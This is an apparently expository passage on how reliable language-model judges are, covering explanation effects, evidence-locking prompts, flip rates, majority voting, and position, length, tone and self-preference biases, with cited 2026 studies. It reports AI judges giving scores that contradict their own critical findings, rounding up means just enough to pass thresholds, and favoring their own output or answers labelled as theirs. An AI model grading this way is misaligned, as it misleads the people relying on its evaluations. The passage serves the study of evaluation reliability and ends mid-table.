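Asking a judge to explain its verdict can change the verdict, even if the explanation comes afterwards, because the request is already in the prompt when the judge answers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested this on pairs of correct and faulty programs. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one benchmark when asked only for a yes or no, and 58.5% when also asked to explain its answer. Its acceptance of faulty programs fell from 2.4% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B also became harsher, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct programs. A judge that was validated without explanations should therefore be validated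 again if they are later turned on.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. It has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing the passages that support each note. It may not yet give a score or a preference, and it cannot change the notes later.
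2. Using only these notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the ranking from the notes.

The researchers compared this with ordinary structured reasoning, in which the prompt tells the judge to evaluate on the same four criteria before deciding but does not lock any evidence. The table gives the range across the five judges. Its last row comes from a separate test in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

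| Result | Plain prompt | Structured reasoning | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels, out of 1,000 | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| Ties with original labels, out of 1,000 | 0 | 76–215 | 825–925 |
| Verdict changed after correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward the padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |

Structured reasoning worked well only when the judges saw no labels. With labels, most of the ties disappeared, and these judges favored the padded summary more than judges with the plain prompt did. A rewrite in a more assertive tone had a similar effect. This may be because a list of criteria gives the judge more ways to justify a preference it already has, such as counting padding as completeness.

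Proof-Before-Preference did much better, mostly by declaring ties, which was the right answer for these pairs. But a judge that called every pair a tie would also appear perfectly cue-invariant, so the method needs testing on pairs with a clear winner. The paper also compares language-model summaries with extractive ones, but it reports those results by judge and not by prompt, so they do not show whether the method can identify a winner.

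It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the locking. Two similar summaries can easily receive the same total when the judge adds up four coarse scores, so a fairer comparison would have been structured reasoning with the same arithmetic but without locked notes. Locking also does not stop labels from influencing the notes, because the judge sees the labels while writing. Removing irrelevant labels from the prompt is more reliable where possible, but length and tone cannot be removed this way because they are part of the text.

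The results cover five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on one task, and have no confidence intervals. They are a good reason to try the method on stronger judges, but they don't show that those judges need it.

### Correct findings that the score ignores

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) found the gap between findings and scores while testing a judge of research artifacts, which are packages of files that hold a project's claims, experiments, code and record of failed attempts. They planted five faults in each of 23 artifacts. The judge, an agent built on Claude, had to list its findings, grade their severity, and score the artifact from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

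One of the planted faults was a claim recommending an approach that the project's record marked as a dead end. The judge found this fault in all 23 artifacts and called it critical in 22. The rubric prescribes a 1 on the relevant dimension when the record contradicts the claims, and a 2 even when the documentation is merely formulaic. The judge gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 cases where it had called the fault critical.

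The judge also rounded up its overall mean for 17 of the 23 artifacts, by just enough to clear the acceptance threshold. Yet it found 95 of the 115 faults. Most of those it missed were experiments that referred to a nonexistent claim, which a simple program could have caught.

This result comes from one judge on deliberately damaged material, but a similar gap appears in the grading of real papers. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT-4o gave an article the highest score while advising on how to make it more rigorous. In several other cases, the AI reviews listed limitations in significance and methods, as the human reviewers had, but their tone was more positive and their scores were not low.

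Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge should produce only the findings and that a program should calculate the score from them. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of planning by language models, the judge lists the rubric items that a plan fails, with quoted evidence, and a formula gives the score. This prevents generous rounding and scores that contradict the findings, but an irrelevant label can still affect which findings the judge lists.

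### Whether rationales make judges auditable

People often defend LLM judges on the ground that, unlike a bare score, a written rationale lets someone audit the verdict. The argument needs three premises:

1. A reader can check each stated reason against the candidate.
2. The stated reasons are what produced the verdict.
3. The verdict follows from those reasons under the rubric.

If all three hold, anyone who has checked the reasons has also checked the verdict. Invented flaws are consistent with the claim that reasons are checkable, because a reader discovers them by checking. The research-artifact audit undermines the claim that verdicts follow from the stated reasons, but a reader can see that failure by comparing the findings with the score and the rubric.

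The label experiments are the strongest evidence against trusting a judge's explanation, because they show that the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Even a careful reader cannot detect this from the rationale, because the real cause may not appear there. The only way to find out is to remove or change the suspected cause and run the judge again.

When a rubric ties a definite score to a definite fault, a good reason can justify a verdict regardless of what caused it. If the parcel reply really misstates the refund policy, it deserves a low score whatever prompted the judge to give one. Good reasons are weaker support for comparisons and overall impressions, where both candidates usually have real merits. A judge that favored texts labelled as recent could justify every choice with true statements, and the preference would show only in the pattern across many verdicts.

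A judge and an expert can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) compared judges with clinicians on whether answers to patients' questions left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician said the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge said it lacked advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as preeclampsia. Both omissions may have been real, but someone revising the answer from the judge's rationale would not have added the warning.

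A rationale is still useful as a list of claims to check. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, began checking rationales after its judge gave credit for empty outputs in early trials. Fixed rules flag suspicious scores, and a second judge from another model family compares the score and rationale with the agent's actual work. If the work does not support the score, the score becomes zero.

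Writing out reasons can also make a judge more consistent, whether or not those reasons reveal the cause of its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that gave reasons before the verdict with judges that answered directly. Without the reasons, most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest did not change or improved slightly.

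## Different verdicts from the same judge on the same candidate

Suppose the shop runs its judge ten times on the parcel reply with the same prompt, and the judge returns a 3 six times, a 4 three times and a 2 once. The most common verdict is 3, and four runs in ten gave something else, so the flip rate is 40%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it as

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max_v n_v}{N}$$

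where $n_v$ is the number of runs that returned verdict $v$ and $N$ is the total number of runs.

Some studies use "flip rate" for a different quantity. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) defines it as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. The ten parcel runs form 45 pairs, of which 27 disagree, so the flip rate by this definition is 60% rather than 40%. For a judge that seldom varies, Ayyagari's figure is nearly twice Yagubyan's.

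### Other reasons for conflicting verdicts

Strictly speaking, run-to-run inconsistency means that the judge's verdict varies while its input stays the same. Rewording the prompt may also change which verdict the judge usually gives. Yagubyan tested this with two prompts that meant the same thing, using ten pairs of answers and two judges. The majority verdict over 20 runs changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and answer pair. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because 20 runs are too few to reliably identify the more common verdict when the split is almost even. Repeating a single prompt would not reveal the effect of its wording, however many runs were made.

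Two judge models can also disagree even when each is consistent, and this may account for more of the variation than differences between one judge's runs. In *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, three judge models scored the same outputs. The scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

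Finally, a judge's verdicts can contradict one another, as when it scores one reply higher but prefers the other in a direct comparison. This can happen even if the judge gives the same scores and the same preference every time it is run.

### Where the variation comes from

Above temperature zero, verdicts vary more when the probabilities are more evenly divided between them. A verdict with a probability of 98% will come back almost every time, while two verdicts at 52% and 48% will each come back about half the time.

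*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested several judges, including a decision model called Jev, which outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through the same material, that probability usually changed, and in one setup it was identical all five times for only 4.2% of cases. The verdict changed in only about 3% of cases, all of which had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

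Missing information seems to add to the variation. When Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro score MT-Bench answers, 11.4% of the scores for first-turn answers changed at least once in ten runs. For second-turn answers, which the judge saw without the first turn, the share was 17.7%. When a second-turn answer revises the first, the judge has to infer what the original was like.

The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation in practice, though in theory it should. Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4, but to 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first.

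A provider processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of such additions. According to the article quoted by Willison (2025), the results vary mainly because the server load, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities from one minute to the next. This matters only where two tokens are almost equally likely, but a long rationale contains many such points, and a different token at any of them can change the score.

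### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with sampling on. The judges decided whether summaries were faithful to their sources on the SummaC benchmark, and chose between chat models' answers on MT-Bench. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, calculated by treating the three runs as three raters.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
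|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

By convention, researchers want at least 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict three times on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

Haldar and Hockenmaier then turned sampling off on SummaC and compared the verdicts with human labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, went from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen3. None of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, though the researchers describe them as a loss of performance. It is safer to conclude that turning sampling off made the judges repeatable but not more accurate. It also hides close cases from the user, because a judge that would otherwise give one verdict 52% of the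 time and the other 48% now gives the first every time.

In Yagubyan's experiment, verdicts flipped much more often on some pairs of answers than on others. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025, compared 29 pairs 50 times each at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Each judge's flip rate exceeded 20% on 8 pairs (28%), while GPT-4o-mini never flipped on 8 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini never flipped on 10. The highest rate for a pair was 56%, which was possible only because the judges could also declare a tie.

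Neither judge is close to the current frontier. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and an ordinary mix of good and bad answers would produce fewer flips. The experiment randomized which answer came first, so some flips reflect a preference for a position as well as variation between repeated runs. At temperature 0 the mean flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, and if the order still varied, it may explain some of the remaining flips.

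Pointwise scores also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale when a judge scored the same answer repeatedly. That is larger than the average gap between the two answers in a pair, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If two answers are each scored once and get an 8 and a 9, the difference is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

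Newer judges appear more consistent across repeated runs, at least at temperature 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 17 judges three to five times on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows alpha across the runs for some of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 |
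| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| Mean of all 17 | 0.944 | 0.913 |

Temperature, rather than progress in the models, probably explains much of the contrast with *Rating Roulette*. Llama 3.3 70B reaches 0.954 here, while a closely related Llama judge scored 0.27 on MT-Bench with sampling on. The prompts and item selection differed, so the comparison is rough. The newer models stand out mainly on the harder benchmark, where the older ones become less consistent. Norman and colleagues also suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering.

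Ayyagari's results, also at temperature 0, are a little less reassuring. Each judge made ten runs through Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, comparing ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline in each run. On average, two runs by the same judge disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, Sonnet 4.5's rate was 9.7%. Gemini's 4.9% corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 3% on Yagubyan's definition. Again, all the disagreement came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of them, and on those about 40% of run pairs disagreed.

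Haiku's near-perfect steadiness may be overstated, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud platform from storing a response and serving it again, which would make a judge look more consistent than it is. Norman and colleagues disabled response caching, and in their test Haiku 4.5 was slightly less steady than the average judge. Differences in tasks and serving platforms may also explain why the two results disagree, but anyone measuring flip rates should turn caching off first.

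Smaller studies suggest that consistency still varies among strong models. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) ran its judges three times on 30 questions. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. For two later models, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports only how often the judge kept its decision when the two research ideas it was comparing swapped places. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at least 89% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80%. These figures don't separate the effect of position from ordinary run-to-run variation.

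### How many votes a stable verdict needs

The usual remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If there are two possible verdicts, the runs are independent, and each run gives the judge's usual verdict with probability $p$, then the majority of an odd number $n$ of runs gives it with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.86, close to Yagubyan's average, the probability for a majority of three votes is 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14, or about 95%. For a majority of five, it is about 98%.

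In Yagubyan's data, however, three votes reached only about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. The arithmetic goes wrong because it applies the average to every item. Suppose instead that the judge is perfectly steady on 65% of the items and splits 60 to 40 on the other 35%. A single run still matches the usual verdict 86% of the time, but extra votes now help much less:

| Votes | Every item at 86% | 65% of items at 100%, 35% at 60% |
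|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 91.4% |

The steady items don't need the extra votes, and the divided ones need far more than eleven. In this invented case, reaching 95% overall takes nearly 30 votes per item. Yagubyan found the same pattern. Three votes were enough to reach 95% on the 14 pairs with flip rates under 10%. The other 15 pairs needed 15 votes to reach even 90%, and 50 votes were not enough for 95%.

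Running every item the same number of times therefore makes little sense. Yagubyan suggests a first screen of 5 to 10 runs, followed by 20 to 50 on the items with split verdicts. For a pair that splits 26 to 24, though, even a reliable majority would mean little, because the judge cannot separate the two answers. Recording a tie or asking a person is better than running the judge more times.

Majority voting can also bring a judge slightly closer to human labels. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority of three runs had a balanced accuracy 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than the average single run, and it also beat the runs without sampling. One plausible reason is that sampling produces several different rationales, while a judge without sampling produces only one. The gain is small because voting removes only the errors that vary between runs. If a judge misreads the refund policy in eight runs out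 of ten, a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more likely.

### Noise in benchmark averages

Flips matter less when the result is an average over many items, because some favor a model and others go against it, so they partly cancel. If flips are independent and each verdict has two possible outcomes, variation of the size Yagubyan measured gives a model's number of wins on a 100-question benchmark a standard deviation of only about three. Yagubyan overstates the danger by calculating that, at a flip rate of 13.6%, such a benchmark has 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to reverse the order of models up to ten points apart "with non-trivial probability".

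Three points can still decide a ranking when the models are close. Dalerci and colleagues measured how much scores varied between runs for MÖVE by having GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The 95% intervals for the average score were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated scores for a single item had a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, so the standard deviation for the average of 200 items should be about 0.05/√200, or 0.0035. This gives an expected interval about 0.014 wide, in line with the measured widths.

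These intervals are narrow, but so are the gaps between neighboring models. On MÖVE's summarization task, 39 models score between 0.46 and 0.78, with an average gap of less than 0.01. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

Running the judge more times would not necessarily sharpen such a ranking. Ayyagari separated the judge's noise from the uncertainty that comes from using a limited set of questions. When Gemini judged ten models on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighboring pairs in the ranking were too close to tell apart. The number was still six after the calculation removed all of the judge's run-to-run variation, so only more questions would help in that case.

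The noisier judges did change the upper ranks. With Sonnet 4.5, the set of top three models differed in more than half of the pairs of runs, although first place never changed. Even with Gemini, two Llama models with nearly equal win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (0.396 and 0.393) swapped places in four of the ten runs. A developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported either one as the better model.

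### Verdicts that contradict one another

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measure two kinds of logical inconsistency. The first is a conflict between scores and choices. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the scores of two answers, and let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge prefers $x$ in a direct comparison, −1 if it prefers $y$, and 0 for a tie. The verdicts conflict when

$$\operatorname{sign}(S_x - S_y) \neq C(x,y)$$

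The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which this holds, including pairs where the judge gives both answers the same score but still prefers one.

The second measure, the non-transitivity ratio, is the share of answer sets that contain at least one inconsistent chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues used sets of four and five answers. They count a chain as inconsistent if the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, or if it calls A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but does not call A and C a tie.

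TrustJudge attributes the first problem largely to coarse scales. The parcel judge, for example, gives the reply a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. For another reply, the probabilities might be 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 3 for both, although the judge favors the first. TrustJudge instead averages the scores, weighted by probability, which gives 3.2 for the first reply and 2.8 for the second. It also asks the judge for scores on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and converts them back to the original scale.

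For comparisons, the usual protocol shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds each verdict's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives reply A 60%, reply B 30% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and 40%, 50% and 10% when B comes first. The usual protocol records a tie, because each reply wins once. TrustJudge compares totals of 100, 80 and 20 and chooses A. When the verdicts differ, another version of TrustJudge keeps the one from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

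With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, the conflict ratio fell from 23.3% to 14.9% and the non-transitivity ratio from 15.2% to 4.4%. The method needs no further training.

These reductions partly reflect how the measures treat ties. Most of the original transitivity violations involved ties, so a method that declares fewer ties has fewer opportunities for violations. Such violations aren't always mistakes, either. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a sensible grader might find both differences too small to call and still see that A is better than C. Wang and colleagues also report that TrustJudge's choices matched the reference verdicts more often, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the judge. But their accuracy measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference names a winner, which again favors a method that avoids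 ties. The lower conflict ratio is better evidence for TrustJudge, because in the parcel example the weighted average recovers a real leaning that the rounded score loses.

The main practical obstacle to using TrustJudge is that it needs the judge's token probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study do not reveal. A user without them can estimate the weighted average by sampling the score several times at temperature 1 and taking the mean. The scores from the ten runs on the parcel reply at the start of this section average 3.2.

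## Systematic bias in grading

The parcel judge's ten scores for the same reply average 3.2. An expert might give the reply a 2 because it promises a refund period the shop does not offer. Another hundred runs would make the judge's average more precise but leave it near 3.2, which is still too high.

A simple model separates the two parts of the error. The score on run $i$ is

$$x_i = q + b + e_i$$

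where $q$ is the score the candidate deserves, $b$ is the grading bias, and $e_i$ is noise that averages zero over many runs and has standard deviation $s$. Averaging $k$ independent runs divides the variance of the noise by $k$ and leaves $b$ untouched. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

$$\text{MSE}_k = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

Suppose a judge scores essays an average of 60 points too low on a 1,000-point scale, and its scores for the same essay have a standard deviation of 40. The root mean squared error of a single run is √(3,600 + 1,600), or about 72 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 61, but averaging more runs can't reduce it below 60.

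A bias that is the same for every candidate shifts all the scores equally, so it can push a candidate below a pass mark but doesn't change the ranking. A bias that depends on something irrelevant, such as an answer's length or authorship, changes the ranking too.

### Position

In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers can affect the verdict. A language model reads one answer before the other, and it may also be more likely to write "A" than "B" regardless of their content. Swapping the answers tests for this effect. If the judge then picks the other answer, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls the change a position flip.

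Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran this test on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% from each of four MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, higher accuracy went with fewer changed verdicts (a correlation of −0.96), but every judge changed some.

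Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. This measure can understate how much answer order affects a judge. If half of the verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped favor the first answer and half favor the second, the gap is zero however many verdicts flip.

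The same model can favor the second option on one task and the first on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary in 83% of the cases where order affected its verdict, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. But when Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to 29 questions, the first answer won the majority on 21 of them. A correction based on one task may therefore increase the bias on another.

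The usual protocol is to judge both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This removes the bias but doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't supply the right answer. *Will the Judge Flip?* points out that if one answer really is better, exactly one of the two conflicting verdicts is correct, but the verdicts alone don't show which.

Judges that score one answer at a time avoid bias from the order of answers, but the order of other parts of the prompt, such as the rubric's criteria, can still affect their scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed order of criteria with scores from a balanced set of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested, the top-ranked answer differed between the two for 21% to 38% of prompts. Balancing did not clearly bring the scores closer to human scores, probably because other errors remained.

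### Length

Longer answers often contain more of what a reader needs, so an LLM judge may use length as a shortcut for assessing quality. Chen and colleagues' results on MT-Bench suggest that people may do the same, and a model trained on human preferences could easily learn to reward length for its own sake.

Yang, Hou and Yang added fixed, harmless padding to answers to separate the effect of length from that of content. They measured a bias of 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 13% for the MiniMax models.

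Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. They paired correct solutions to school mathematics problems with wrong ones of similar length, then cut each correct solution down to its final answer, leaving about two tokens against 139 for the wrong one. Across eight judges, verdicts changed from correct to incorrect on 31.3% of the examples.

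That figure probably overstates the bias. The cut removed reasoning as well as length, and a judge could defensibly prefer an answer that shows its working, unless its result is wrong. The judges were also 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The padding test is a cleaner measure, and its 13% is a better guide to capable recent judges.

Length control is a statistical correction. An analyst fits a model that predicts the judge's verdicts from the systems being compared and the difference in length between their replies, then calculates what the verdicts would have been at equal length. This calculation cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. If one parcel reply is longer because it explains how to claim the refund, length control takes away credit that the reply deserves. The correlations between length and verdict that Norman and colleagues report for their judges have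 the same weakness.

### A judge's own output

Developers often have a model judge its own answers, or compare their model with rivals using a judge from the same family as their model. If the judge favors its own output, the comparison is unfair. But a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a high rating alone does not prove bias.

With an answer key, the two cases can be told apart. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write programs and judge whether each program passed each of a set of tests. Running the tests gave the true result. For every judge, the researchers calculated

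$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failed tests that it marks as passed}}{\text{average of the same share for unrelated models}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient toward all models has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, and between 1.7 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-235B, at 0.8, showed no self-preference.

GPT-5 was right in 97% of all its verdicts, and the ratio of 20 doesn't mean that it usually passed its own faulty code. The ratio also isn't explained by how hard the programs were to judge. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how well all twelve judges had assessed them, GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but remained between 7 and 15 in the other three.

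A more mundane explanation is still possible. A model that misunderstands a problem will write a program based on that misunderstanding and may then check the program against the same misunderstanding, even if the model has no preference for its own work and cannot recognize it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for a judge's general weakness on questions it cannot answer. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured the probability that the judge would prefer it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured again. Self-preference is the difference:

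$$\Delta = P(\text{own inferior answer wins}) - P(\text{another model's inferior answer wins})$$

If a judge has a 50% chance of choosing its own wrong answer over the right one, and a 45% chance of choosing another model's wrong answer over the right one, only 5 percentage points can count as self-preference. The other 45 are due to the judge being poor at this question.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. The results were similar when the researchers used only other models' answers with the same mistake, so shared misunderstandings are unlikely to explain the rest.

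The remaining self-preference is small on average but large for some judges. On the AlpacaEval questions, Gemma-2-9B's apparent self-preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9%. On a multiple-choice test, three of the larger Qwen and Llama models still showed a self-preference of 17 to 23 points, although each figure comes from at most 66 questions. Most of the judges date from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5's ratio of 20 would hold under the same control.

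Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the comparison needs another estimate of quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose instead of write, to avoid the usual problem of recognizable writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them.

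Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for each model's average quality as a selector and each judge's severity, self-preference on the average score was effectively zero (0.003 points). That estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything, and including them raises it to 0.18. A further analysis of all ten judges, which let the effect vary by judge, found no significant self-preference.

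Chae and colleagues then told the judges whose work they were scoring, sometimes falsely. The judges gave scores 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when the work was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model". The difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. The true source of the work had no detectable effect.

Judges in these experiments rated their own work highly mostly because it was good or because they judged hard questions poorly. Some models still showed a real preference for their own work on some tasks, and an authorship label could create one where none existed, but self-preference was more limited than people often claim. Chae and colleagues' design could not detect a preference for familiar wording, because the selections contained none of the models' own wording. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference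 was associated with a judge's ability to recognize its own output and with output length, but less with how predictable the text was to the judge.

Authorship labels should be removed. Where the text may cause the bias, the standard remedy is a judge from another model family. A different version from the same family is not enough, since Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favor models from their own family. Even separate families can be related, because developers train models on text written by other companies' models.

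The remedy matters most when rankings are close. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for how harshly it grades overall. The small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 points more. Llama 4 judges showed no such tendency. The panel's scores are only a proxy for the correct ones, but a 4-point difference would reorder many leaderboards.

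### Authority, tone and polish

LLM judges also respond to signals that usually accompany quality, such as endorsement by others, a confident tone or a professional format. Yang, Bao and colleagues tested endorsement and tone with the same eight judges as in their length test. When they added a false statement that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, judgments changed from correct to incorrect in 12.5% of the examples. To test tone, they had GPT-4o rewrite science answers so that the correct one sounded sad or frustrated and the wrong ones cheerful, with the meaning unchanged. This changed judgments from correct to incorrect in 15% of the examples.

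The same paper proposes correcting the judge with a separate model trained to detect bias. This model reads the candidates and the verdict, then writes an analysis of whether length, position, popularity or tone has biased the verdict. If it finds bias, the judge reconsiders, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

With the 8-billion-parameter version of this detector, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72% to 91% on the shortened mathematics answers, but only from 52% to 59% on pairs with the false majority. A detector may learn a crude rule, such as choosing the shorter answer. When the researchers reversed the test so that the longer answer was always correct, a detector trained without written reasoning fell to zero accuracy, while the one trained to reason remained accurate. Both detectors were trained on artificial examples of four known biases,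 so there is little assurance that either would work on other biases.

Deleting labels from the prompt removes false claims of majority support and prestigious names, but it leaves differences in tone and polish. A program can rewrite all the candidates in one neutral style, but the judge then grades the rewrites, which may add or omit content.

### Leniency and severity

Polished writing may have contributed to GPT-4o's failure as a judge of legal exam answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The official examiners marked the models' written judgments. GPT-4o, given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, then marked the same judgments.

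| Script written by | Examiners, out of 100 | GPT-4o, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed three scripts that the examiners had failed. The gap was widest for the use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave every script 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every script 28. The marks for language and style were much closer. Bias towards its own model family is unlikely to be the cause, since the Polish model Bielik gained the most from GPT-4o's marking. Three scripts are too few to estimate GPT-4o's leniency in general, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the case shows that the correct analysis helps little if the judge doesn't apply it.

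Other judges are too harsh. The best measurements come from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit that applied methods developed for human examiners. Twelve judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each at temperature 0.7, although one judge became unavailable before scoring the English essays. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the scores, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards, but the only record of when they were written is Sunkavalli's own.

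The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. ENEM awards up to 1,000 points across five competencies. Two trained people scored each ASAP essay. The table gives the ENEM results for six of the judges. Severity is the average difference from the human score, and it is negative for judges that marked lower.

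| Judge | Severity, in points | Correlation with human scores | Typical error, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
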